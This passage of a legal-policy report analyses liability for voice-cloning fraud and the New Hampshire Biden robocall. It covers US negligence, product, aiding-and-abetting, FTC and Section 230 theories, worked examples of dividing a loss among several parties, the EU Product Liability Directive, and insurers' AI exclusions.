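Speechify appears to have improved much less. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general to investigate the company. The federation's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared, describes how testers uploaded part of a Biden speech to Speechify Studio and made the clone recite the New Hampshire robocall word for word. Speechify now asks users to read a script aloud, but it accepted an unrelated recording. It also voiced a grandchild's plea for $5,000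 for bail. The complaint gives only one side, but anyone with an account can repeat the tests.

### Negligence when someone else does the deliberate harm

To win a negligence case, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused her actual harm. ElevenLabs' obvious defence would be that Steve Kramer deliberately deceived people. Courts are often reluctant to hold a careless person liable for someone else's crime, but they may do so if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless.

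New Hampshire has an unusually relevant precedent. In 1999 a man bought a young woman's workplace address from Docusearch, an online investigation firm, then went there and killed her. In *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), the state's Supreme Court held that an investigator who sells someone's personal information must take reasonable care because stalking and identity theft are foreseeable results, especially when the investigator does not know the client or why he wants the information. The court treated this duty as an exception to the general rule that people need not protect strangers from crime.

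A voice-cloning company that asks users to tick a box and make a small payment is in a similar position. ElevenLabs also had a specific warning almost a year before the robocall. Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse* (2023) describes how users of the online forum 4chan shared fake clips of celebrities such as Emma Watson. The company responded by taking custom voices away from free users, promising a detection tool and banning people reported for harmful content. A claimant could cite the episode to show that ElevenLabs knew the danger, and ElevenLabs could cite its response to show that it had taken reasonable care. It could add that tick-boxes were common in the industry, which would help its case but not settle it, because common practice can still be careless.

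Proving harm would be the bigger obstacle in New Hampshire. The three voters who sued had voted anyway, and they won fixed sums under statutes that, unlike negligence law, do not require proof of loss. A voter who stayed at home because of the call would have lost something important, but a lost vote is hard to value in money. Kathy Sullivan's unwanted phone calls resulted from the false number rather than the cloned voice. The negligence claim would therefore probably fail, though not because Kramer acted deliberately.

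A fraud victim's loss would be more conventional. Hassan's letter describes a New York man who went to prison for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The families thought they had heard relatives in trouble, and victims said the callers had used AI. But courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses caused by a stranger's carelessness, and *Docusearch* concerned a killing. The families would also have to identify the company whose model produced the voice, probably without a recording.

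### Defective design and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A claimant in a strict product liability case has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Whether software counts as a product has long been disputed, and the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida addressed the question for a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025).

Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had become attached to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented characters. The company argued that it provided a service and that courts do not treat words and ideas as products. Judge Anne Conway ruled that Garcia could sue over the app's design, such as its lack of age checks and the characters' humanlike mannerisms, but not over ideas expressed in the app. Like McAuliffe in New Hampshire, Conway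 was ruling only on a motion to dismiss.

The same distinction would help a claimant against a voice-cloning company, because the lack of a consent check is a design choice, much like the lack of an age check. New Hampshire law also defines defects fairly broadly. In *Vautour v. Body Masters* (2001), the state's Supreme Court did not require a man injured by a leg-press machine to prove that a safer design was available. ElevenLabs could reply that its software worked as intended and that Kramer's words misled people. That reply is only partly convincing, because the same words in Kramer's own voice would have had much less effect. Even so, this claim would probably fail too, because strict liability normally compensates physical injury or property damage, and the robocall caused neither.

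*Garcia* matters more for companies whose models run inside other firms' apps. Garcia also sued Google, where the founders of Character Technologies had worked on an earlier language model called LaMDA. She argued that Google had supplied a component of the app. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker was substantially involved in integrating it into the finished product and the integration made the product defective.

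Conway said it would not be enough for the claim against Google to proceed if Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But she let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and had supplied processors without which the app could not have existed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes Google as saying that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claim.

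A vendor that rents the same voice model to thousands of websites is less involved than Google allegedly was. Conway cited an earlier case in which a seat maker had worked with a car company on its seats, but the court did not consider this substantial participation in fitting the seats into the car. The vendor would be more likely to be liable if it helped a particular customer build its service, or if the claimant could show that the model itself was defective.

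### Aiding and abetting

Anyone accused of aiding and abetting a wrong can cite two unanimous Supreme Court decisions in their defense. In the first, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for hosting the group's material. The Court held that liability requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The companies had treated Islamic State like any other user, and failing to remove the group did not count as participation.

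In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of helping dealers who sold weapons to traffickers. Federal law protects gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products, so Mexico had to show that the makers had knowingly joined in breaking the law. The Supreme Court found that Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted. It also held that the makers did not take part in the dealers' crimes by failing to police them more strictly.

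A claim against ElevenLabs would almost certainly fail under these decisions. Carpenter used a tool that was available to any customer, and nobody has produced evidence that anyone at the company knew about his script. A claimant could argue that the company was closer to the wrong than a gun maker, since its computers received Kramer's words and produced the fake voice. But the computers processed the script automatically, which doesn't show that anyone at the company knew what it was for.

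*Garcia* shows what a stronger case might look like. Judge Conway required actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it, and she allowed the claim against Google to continue on both points. Google's own researchers had warned that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text, and Google had tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. Law professor Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* notes that the judge could not yet consider what either company had since done to fix the problem. The finding about knowledge also has a serious weakness, because a 2021 warning about LaMDA does not establish what Google knew about a different company's later app. The ruling came two weeks before *Smith & Wesson*, which made such claims harder.

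A vendor would run a serious risk of liability if it kept serving a customer it knew to be a fraudster. *Taamneh* left room for liability in cases like that of a drug company that, in the 1930s, kept mailing morphine to a doctor in quantities far beyond any legitimate need. A voice-cloning company would have difficulty claiming to be a mere bystander if its staff saw one account producing hundreds of messages in which a grandchild claims to be in jail and pleads for help, and did nothing. This gives vendors an awkward incentive not to monitor their customers, because monitoring creates the knowledge on which liability depends.

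### Contributory liability after *Cox v. Sony*

Copyright law has its own rule on liability for helping others infringe, called contributory infringement, and the Supreme Court narrowed it in March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after repeated notices that those customers were pirating music, and the Court ruled for Cox. Contributory infringement now requires intent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026). A claimant can prove intent only by showing that the company encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, so knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough.

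All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote separately. She would have left room for other forms of secondary liability (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

Against a claim over the fake Biden message, ElevenLabs could cite *Cox* as a sign of how courts regard services with many lawful uses. Audiobooks and dubbing are ordinary reasons to buy a synthetic voice, so the service is not tailored to impersonation, and nobody has suggested that ElevenLabs encouraged Carpenter. But *Cox* is a copyright decision and would not directly govern the claim. American copyright law protects recordings, not voices, and lets people imitate the sounds in a recording as long as they do not copy it.

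Inducement could be a bigger problem for Speechify. The Consumer Federation of America quotes Speechify's claim that people can "clone anyone's voice in seconds" and describes a blog post promoting a Barack Obama voice simulator for pranks. A claimant would still have to link this advertising to a particular unlawful use, since a prank is not necessarily illegal.

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability In Cox* (2026) predicts profound implications for many online businesses. However, AI companies may benefit less than internet providers such as Cox. Cox only carried files, whereas a generative model produces the output itself. A claimant can therefore argue that the vendor infringed copyright directly, and the limits on secondary liability do not apply to direct infringement.

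### Supplying the means of deception

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices even if no individual victim sues. It has long argued that this power covers companies that give others the means to deceive consumers. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), a manufacturer sold shops mostly cotton underwear labelled as wool. The shopkeepers knew the labels were false, but the Supreme Court still held the manufacturer responsible for giving them the means to mislead their customers.

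The theory is harder to apply to a voice model, which has many uses, than to a false label, which has only one. In 2024 the FTC applied it to Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews from very little input. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the FTC was punishing a company because people might misuse its tool. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, later became chairman, and in December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr.

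The FTC has also left a more specific rule unfinished. In 2024 it banned the impersonation of businesses and government bodies. It then proposed extending the ban to the impersonation of individuals, and to companies that supply goods or services when they know, or have reason to know, that a customer will use them for impersonation. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice* asks the agency to resume work on the proposal. "Reason to know" would be much easier to prove than the actual knowledge required for aiding and abetting.

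For now, unfairness is probably the better argument. The FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it, and that its benefits do not outweigh it. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court applied this test to Qchex, a website that let customers create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank account. Fraudsters used it on a large scale. The court held that Qchex had itself caused the injury, even though other people committed the frauds.

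The Consumer Federation of America makes much the same argument about Speechify. It is persuasive because people cannot stop strangers from cloning their voices, and better checks are affordable. The federation's separate claim that the tick-box deceives consumers is weaker, because a person who falsely ticks the box knows that nobody has checked.

Neither theory fits the New Hampshire call well. The FTC's power covers trade and commerce, and Kramer was trying to influence an election. The agency could investigate the sale of the cloning service, but it would have to identify a substantial injury to consumers. It would have a much better case if the same service had helped people steal money.

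### Whether Section 230 covers generated speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It is the main reason people usually cannot sue a social network for a user's libel. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create, because the statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

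A chatbot company has a poor claim to this protection because its model composes the answer, but a voice-cloning company like ElevenLabs has a better one. Kramer wrote every word the cloned voice spoke and asked for Biden's voice, so ElevenLabs could argue that its software only turned his text into sound, as a word processor turns keystrokes into print.

That comparison leaves out the most important part of the message, the sound of the president's voice. The model supplied that sound, which was the reason for using it, whereas a word processor adds nothing misleading to a letter. Courts generally ask whether a service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful. Under that test, Section 230 probably would not protect ElevenLabs from a claim about the imitation, though it might protect the company from a claim about the false voting advice. *Garcia* does not help settle this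 question because the defendants there relied mainly on the First Amendment.

The Consumer Federation of America also points out that Section 230 allows states to enforce laws consistent with it. This helps the federation little, because the same provision blocks inconsistent ones. The statute's exception for intellectual property may be more useful. In *Doe v. Friendfinder Network* (2008), a federal judge in New Hampshire held that the exception covers state rights of publicity, which let people control the use of their identity. The federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states had read the exception more narrowly, so the outcome may depend on where the claimant sues.

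### Laws aimed at tool makers

Tennessee tried to avoid some of these difficulties by writing a rule for the companies that make cloning tools. Its ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security) took effect in July 2024. It lets people sue anyone who uses their voice without permission, or who distributes software or a service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice or likeness without authorisation. Public Citizen, a consumer group, told a Senate subcommittee that the act was an essential safeguard for artists, gig workers and everyday users.

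The "primary purpose" condition greatly narrows the act. A website offering only unauthorised celebrity voices would meet it. ElevenLabs could argue that most customers use its software for lawful narration, so a Tennessee version of the New Hampshire case would probably fail. The Consumer Federation of America has invoked the act against Speechify, which began as a reading aid for people with dyslexia and licenses some of its celebrity voices. A court would have to decide whether to consider the company's whole business or only its cloning feature. If it considered only the feature, the missing consent checks and the offer to clone anyone would count heavily against Speechify.

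A broader law would raise First Amendment problems, because people also use cloned voices for satire and commentary. Tennessee's law exempts such uses to the extent that the Constitution protects them. California's law against deceptive election deepfakes was challenged on First Amendment grounds by the maker of a parody campaign advertisement that imitated Kamala Harris's voice, and a federal judge struck it down in August 2025.

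The free-speech argument may be stronger for voice cloning than for chatbots. In *Garcia*, Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold that a language model's output was speech. She doubted that a person had chosen what to express. A person usually writes the script for a cloned voice, so the output plainly conveys a human message. States can still punish fraud. A law requiring every vendor to verify the consent of the person whose voice is cloned would restrict how people make recordings, whatever the recordings say, and courts tend to judge such laws less strictly than laws that single out particular messages. The requirement would still need an exception for parody, because few politicians would let someone clone their voice to mock them.

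### Models that anyone can download

The safeguards described so far all depend on the vendor running the model. Some developers instead publish the weights, the numbers set in training that make the model work. Anyone with a suitable computer can then clone voices privately. The developer does not see the scripts and cannot close an account or withdraw the copies.

Resemble AI, which had one of the stronger checks in Consumer Reports' test, released a downloadable voice-cloning model called Chatterbox in 2025. It adds an inaudible watermark to its output, but the code is public, so a user can remove the watermarking step. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" that would unlock cloning only after the speaker consented aloud. A website can enforce this gate on its visitors, but someone running the model at home can remove it too. Developers can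 publish a model without the part that copies new voices, or keep the model private, as Microsoft and OpenAI had done with their cloning tools when Biometric Update wrote about them.

Publishing a model's weights makes some claims against the developer harder to win. Without customer records, the developer is very unlikely to know about a particular fraud, so a claim of aiding and abetting would almost certainly fail. A product liability claim may fail if the developer gave the model away without any commercial purpose, and the new EU Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied that way. ElevenLabs' policy also covers offline and on-device use agreed in writing with a customer, but a contract does little against an anonymous downloader.

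Negligence law is more flexible, because a claimant can focus on the decision to publish. Under Conway, a defendant must be in a position to control the risk, and a developer has complete control until it releases the weights. The claimant could argue that a developer that knew it could never recall the model should have tested it more carefully or left out the cloning feature. The developer could reply that similar models were already available, so withholding this one would not have prevented the fraud. That defence gets stronger with every new release, so the first developer to publish a powerful cloning model takes a greater legal risk than those that follow.

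The ELVIS Act could also apply, since it covers anyone who makes an algorithm or software available. But the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Governments can still regulate what code does, and another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs. Weights are harder to classify because they are long lists of numbers. No programmer wrote them, and few people could read them as an expression of ideas.

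A site that hosts other people's models is in a different legal position from the developer. The weights are information that somebody else provided, so Section 230 may well protect the host from claims that treat it as the publisher of that information. The host can remove a model after a complaint, but it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

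## How a loss is divided among several responsible parties

When a court holds several parties liable for the same harm, it must decide how much each one pays. The rule it uses matters most when one party has no money. The rule also affects what the parties do beforehand, because a firm that expects to pay only a small part of any loss has less reason to prevent it.

### One loss under different rules

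Suppose a cloned-voice fraud costs a victim $100,000, and a court assigns 40 per cent of the fault to the operator, 30 per cent to the calling platform, 20 per cent to the model vendor and 10 per cent to the carrier. The operator has spent the money and cannot pay anything.

Under proportionate liability, which American lawyers also call several liability, each party owes only its own share. The victim collects $60,000 from the three companies but does not recover the operator's $40,000.

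Under joint and several liability, she can demand the whole $100,000 from any one of the four, and she will choose one that can pay. That party then brings contribution claims, which are lawsuits to recover the others' shares. If everyone could pay, each party would ultimately pay the same as under proportionate liability. But nobody can recover the operator's $40,000, so the three companies have to absorb it.

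When one responsible party cannot pay its share of a loss, American courts and legislatures mostly divide the shortfall in proportion to fault, according to Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* In the California case *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, the court refused to split an insolvent party's share equally and instead raised the other two parties' shares from 10 and 40 per cent to 20 and 80 per cent. A victim who was partly at fault may also have to absorb some of the shortfall, as an injured driver did in *Ambriz v. Kress*.

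An indemnity clause is a promise in a contract to cover another party's liability. If the platform has promised to cover claims against the vendor, the vendor can recover what it pays from the platform. The victim never agreed to the clause and can still collect from the vendor, so the vendor bears the risk that the platform goes bankrupt.

| Party | Share of fault | Pays under proportionate liability | Pays under joint liability, after contribution | Pays under joint liability if the platform indemnifies the vendor |
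|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (insolvent) | 40% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Platform | 30% | $30,000 | $50,000 | $83,333 |
| Vendor | 20% | $20,000 | $33,333 | $0 |
| Carrier | 10% | $10,000 | $16,667 | $16,667 |
| Loss left with the victim | | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |

Joint liability can be very hard on a party that did little wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe a $100,000 loss for which one defendant is 1 per cent at fault, a poorer defendant is 98 per cent at fault, and the victim is 1 per cent at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the first defendant alone. Many states therefore impose joint liability only on a defendant whose fault reaches a threshold, most commonly 50 or 51 per cent. None of the four parties in the table would reach it, so the victim would again collect $60,000.

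The New Hampshire voters faced a version of this problem because the calling companies settled without paying and the award is against Steve Kramer alone.

### How jurors assign the percentages

Juries usually decide the shares of fault, and AI may complicate their task. Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI. In one, a fake kidnapping involved a voice cloned from TikTok videos. The participants divided the fault among the victim, the person using the AI system, the company that deployed it and the system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

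About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story. When they had to reassign that blame, they gave some of it to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system. Much of the change was rescaling, in which everyone's share grew in proportion, but 26 answers moved more blame to the victim or the user than rescaling would explain. Moving blame to the victim reduces her compensation, and moving it to a user who cannot pay may do the same.

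In a final round, the researchers explained rules such as joint liability and showed participants how their percentages would translate into payments. Few changed their answers enough to alter who had to pay. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could safely impose joint liability on anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI, because jurors would be unlikely to invent fault to make a rich company pay.

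The finding is encouraging, but the participants answered alone and no real money was at stake. The proposal would also have done little for the victim of the fake kidnapping. In the group used to test joint liability, 44 of the 52 answers to that story assigned no fault to the deploying company. The researchers had written the story to suggest this result, but it illustrates a limit of joint liability, which only helps a victim who has already shown that a solvent party did something wrong.

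In certain discrimination cases, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

### The cheapest avoider and the gatekeeper

These rules divide a loss according to past wrongdoing, whereas economists of law usually start by asking which rule would prevent the most harm at the least cost. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally put the cost of an accident on the party that can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to compare the cost of precautions with the cost of accidents, and the court does not have to.

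In a fraud, the cheapest avoider is the fraudster, who only has to stop. But he is often hard to find or unable to pay, so the practical question is which of the other parties can prevent the harm most cheaply. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) deals with parties of this kind, who can block someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. He thought the law should make them liable only under four conditions:

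- practicable penalties do not deter the wrongdoers themselves;
- the gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to step in;
- they can prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has;
- the law can induce them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

The third condition causes the most trouble for voice cloning. A vendor with strict consent checks stops little fraud if the customer can download an open model instead. A calling platform is somewhat better placed to stop it, because reaching thousands of people in an hour requires equipment and a carrier willing to take the calls. But a platform that checks its customers will still lose dishonest ones to a platform that doesn't, unless the same rule covers both.

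### A worked example

A calculation can show how dividing a loss affects precautions. Suppose a harm costs $100,000 and has a 10 per cent chance of happening, so the expected loss is $10,000. The platform could run a check that costs $2,000 and cuts the chance to 4 per cent. This reduces the expected loss by $6,000, so the check is worth running. The vendor could run a check that costs $4,000 and cuts the chance to 7 per cent. This reduces the expected loss by only $3,000, so society is better off without it.

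If the platform alone had to pay for the harm, it would make its check. But suppose the operator, platform, vendor and carrier each bear a quarter of any loss, whether or not they were careless. The check now saves the platform only $1,500, a quarter of the $6,000 benefit, so the platform skips it. The other three parties would receive the remaining $4,500 without paying for the check.

Joint liability does not change this if everyone can pay, because contribution claims bring the platform's share back to a quarter. If two of the four parties cannot pay, the platform's share rises to half. Making the check then saves the platform $3,000, so it does. Under proportionate liability, the platform would still owe only a quarter, so it would skip the check, and the victim would also lose half her compensation.

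| Rule | Platform's expected cost without the check | With the check, including its $2,000 cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform bears the whole loss | $10,000 | $6,000 | Checks |
| Four equal shares, all able to pay | $2,500 | $3,000 | Skips |
| Joint liability, two unable to pay | $5,000 | $4,000 | Checks |
| Proportionate liability, two unable to pay | $2,500 | $3,000 | Skips |
| Negligence, with a quarter share if careless | $2,500 | $2,000 | Checks |

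The platform will make the check whenever it bears more than a third of the loss, since $2,000 is a third of $6,000. The vendor never makes its check, even if it bears the whole loss, which is the right result with these numbers.

A court could solve this problem by making the platform pay for everything, but that fails if several parties could take worthwhile precautions. Suppose instead that each of the four could spend $800 on a check that cuts the chance of harm by two percentage points, saving $2,000. Each would make its check only if it bore more than 40 per cent of the loss, and four such shares come to more than 160 per cent. Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) for people who produce something together and share the proceeds. If the shares add up to exactly what the team produces, no division gives every member the right incentive to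 work. One remedy is to make the members' combined penalty larger than the loss, with the excess going to an outsider. In theory, a fine paid to the state on top of damages could do this.

### How a negligence rule changes the result

Under a negligence rule, a party that takes reasonable care pays nothing, whereas so far the parties have had to pay whether or not they were careful. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the expected loss it prevents. By that test, the platform should make its $2,000 check, and the vendor can skip its $4,000 check without being negligent.

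Under the negligence rule, the platform makes the check even if it would bear only a quarter of the loss. Skipping the check exposes it to a quarter of the full $10,000, or $2,500, while making the check costs $2,000 and removes that liability entirely. Under strict liability, the check saved the platform less because it still had to pay its share of the harms that the check failed to prevent. Under the negligence rule, the victim bears those harms unless another party was at fault and can pay.

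The result also depends on how the court treats causation. Of every ten harms that occur when the platform skips its check, four would have occurred even with the check. If the court could identify those four and excuse the platform from paying for them, the platform's expected bill would fall from $2,500 to $1,500, and it would skip the check again. A court that cannot identify them may hold the platform liable for all ten, since the check would more likely than not have prevented any given one.

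Courts have none of these numbers. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much a consent check or a review of recordings reduces fraud, and the companies that could produce one have little reason to. Even a small error in an estimate can change who is held responsible. If a judge believed that the vendor's check would cut the chance of harm to 5 per cent instead of 7, the check would seem to save $5,000, and the vendor would have to spend $4,000 on a check that wasn't worth the cost. Judges therefore tend to rely on what similar firms do and what regulators require. This works badly when the whole industry is careless or the regulator's standard is as vague as the FCC's was on attestation.

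Strict liability requires less of the court, because the firm does the sums. The court or legislature still has to choose the right firm.

### Defendants who cannot pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) explains what happens when a party has less money than the harm would cost. The party cannot lose more than it owns, so it treats any larger loss as if it were only that amount. Suppose the platform is solely liable for a $100,000 loss but has only $25,000. Its check cuts the chance of losing that money by six percentage points, which is worth $1,500 to the platform. The check costs more than that, so the platform skips it. A platform that could pay in full but was liable for only a quarter of the loss would make the same choice.

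Shavell found that this problem is less severe under negligence rules. The same platform would face a 10 per cent chance of losing $25,000 if it skipped the check, and no liability if it made the check. Making the check would save it an expected $2,500, so it would pay for the check. On these numbers, the platform would need about $33,000 in assets to have reason to make the check under strict liability, but only $20,000 under negligence.

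This is an argument for negligence when the intermediaries are small companies, as many internet phone providers are. It also supports joint liability for the firms that deal with these companies. A carrier that might have to pay a customer's share has a reason to check whether the customer is a real business with money or insurance. But carriers may also refuse honest small customers because they are hard to distinguish from dishonest ones.

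### Bargaining along the chain

The worked example assumes that the parties cannot bargain with each other. If they could, the other three would pay the platform to make its check, because the platform needs only another $500 to make the check worthwhile and they would gain $4,500. In a market where everyone can bargain, how the law divides the loss might therefore make little difference to safety.

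*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI supply chain in which a single provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each firm over the fee that firm will pay. The firms decide on their own safety spending and compete for customers. Initially, only the firms pay for accidents. If a regulator transfers part of that existing liability to the provider, safety spending and profits stay the same because the provider charges higher fees.

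Adding new liability is different. In Tsoy's model, the incentive to spend on safety depends on this product:

(1 − a − w) × b

In an economic model of AI companies' safety spending, new liability for accidents that more safety work could prevent leads the companies to spend more on safety. New liability for accidents that even a perfectly trained AI system would cause makes the whole business less profitable, so they spend less. Greater liability therefore improves safety only if it falls mostly on harms that the companies can reduce.

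The provider may still spend too little on safety, because its fees bring it only part of the benefit. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards do not reduce safety spending, though strict ones can drive companies out of the market. He contrasts this with a 2025 model by Laufer and colleagues, in which weak safety regulation can backfire. Their model has only one firm buying from the provider and represents bargaining differently.

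Tsoy's conclusion about splitting liability is plausible for a vendor and a business customer that negotiate a contract. It applies much less to the New Hampshire robocall. ElevenLabs and Lingo had no dealings with each other, so neither could have paid the other to take more care. Tsoy also leaves catastrophic harms out of the model and assumes that every party can pay.

*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) gives a more general model of losses that pass along a chain and considers how to make each party choose the right party to pass the loss to. Many liability rules would do this in theory, including some that spread losses among everyone, but the paper argues against such rules because they are hard to enforce and unstable. The model assumes that everyone knows the rule and the size of the loss, which is a strong assumption because companies often cannot see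 beyond their immediate suppliers.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The European Union has chosen strict, joint liability for defective products and has explicitly extended it to software. Its *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. The consolidated text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, while the old law still covers earlier products.

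European law treats software as a product whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and it treats the developer of an AI system as the manufacturer. American courts still disagree on this. European law does not treat information alone as a product, so a misleading audio file is not a defective product, although the software that generated it might be.

The manufacturer of a finished product is liable for defective components that it integrated or allowed others to integrate. The component's maker is liable too. A website operator that builds a voice model into its service could therefore be liable alongside the model's vendor. The vendor has a defence if the fault lay in the operator's design or instructions, for example if the operator had told the vendor to leave out a consent check. A company that builds a free, non-commercial open-source model into its product is liable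 for the model's defects, but the model's developer is not.

A company that substantially changes a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer, but not for defects in parts it did not change. This rule is fairer than the draft AI Act's rule on unintended uses, which Cobbe and colleagues criticised.

Where several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can recover full compensation from any of them, and national law governs how the companies then divide the cost among themselves. The Directive makes an exception to help small software firms, under which a manufacturer can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from such a firm if its software component proves defective. The injured person can still sue the small firm, because no contract can limit her rights.

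A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce a manufacturer's liability either. If a hacker exploits a security flaw that made a product defective, the manufacturer still owes full compensation. A voice-cloning vendor might therefore be unable to reduce its liability by blaming the fraudster, but the claimant would first have to persuade a court that the missing safeguard made the software defective. If the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove, she may only need to show that a defect is likely. The court will then presume the defect unless the vendor rebuts the presumption.

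These rules would still not have helped most of the victims discussed so far. The Directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. A parent who needed psychiatric treatment after a fake kidnapping call might recover its cost from the vendor, but not the ransom. A voter who stayed home because of a false message would recover nothing.

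Victims may also have to wait, because the Directive takes effect through national laws. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline. People generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a private company until their country has adopted it. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on liability for careless uses of AI, and lawmakers disagreed in October 2026 over whether to revive such rules, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

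### What vendors' contracts shift to customers

Vendors' terms often divide the risk by type of claim. Under its business terms of November 2023, for example, OpenAI agreed to cover customers if someone sued them over intellectual property infringement by the service. Customers had to cover OpenAI against claims arising from their own applications, their inputs or a breach of OpenAI's rules. The terms generally capped OpenAI's liability to a customer at what that customer had paid in the previous 12 months.

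Dividing a loss between a vendor and its customer is reasonable where each covers what it controls, since the vendor knows what it trained its model on and the customer knows what its application is for. But the customer may also have to pay for harm that began with a fault in the model, because the claim against the vendor arose from the customer's application. The vendor then has less incentive to fix the fault, and a small customer lacks the bargaining power to change the terms.

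Consumers may have to accept similar terms. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan makes customers bear losses caused by its AI agent, and the new EU rules would not help them because those rules do not cover lost money.

A contract can divide a loss only between the parties that signed it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that such agreements settle responsibility between a provider and a deployer but do nothing for the person harmed. It also warns, following Shavell's work on accidents, that a party that does not bear a loss will spend too little on preventing it. An indemnity can cause this underspending. If the platform in the worked example has agreed to cover the vendor, the vendor loses money only when the platform cannot pay.

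### What insurers now exclude

Insurance could help when a victim goes unpaid or a defendant is bankrupt. Nguyen and colleagues quote a California judge, Roger Traynor, who argued in 1944 that manufacturers could insure against injuries and spread the cost "among the public as a cost of doing business". Traynor's argument depends on insurers being willing to sell the cover.

Until recently, ordinary business insurance policies covered many AI-related losses because they did not mention AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) describes how insurers are ending this "silent AI" cover. They have little history to base prices on, and one faulty system can produce thousands of identical claims at once.

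In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes two narrower forms. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from policies covering products and completed work.

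The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, is worded very broadly. It excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines as any machine-based learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses". The exclusion is not expressly limited to AI that the policyholder used, so an insurer could argue that it applies to a company that merely sold or distributed something a supplier had designed with AI. A court might read it more narrowly, since courts usually interpret unclear exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

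John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Brokers have an interest in selling more cover, but the exclusion's wording supports his concern.

The exclusions would have made little difference in New Hampshire. Standard general liability policies already exclude claims under the TCPA, and a fraud victim's lost savings are usually neither bodily injury nor property damage. The exclusions matter more to a company whose AI product might physically hurt someone, particularly in Europe, where the company could be liable even if it wasn't careless.

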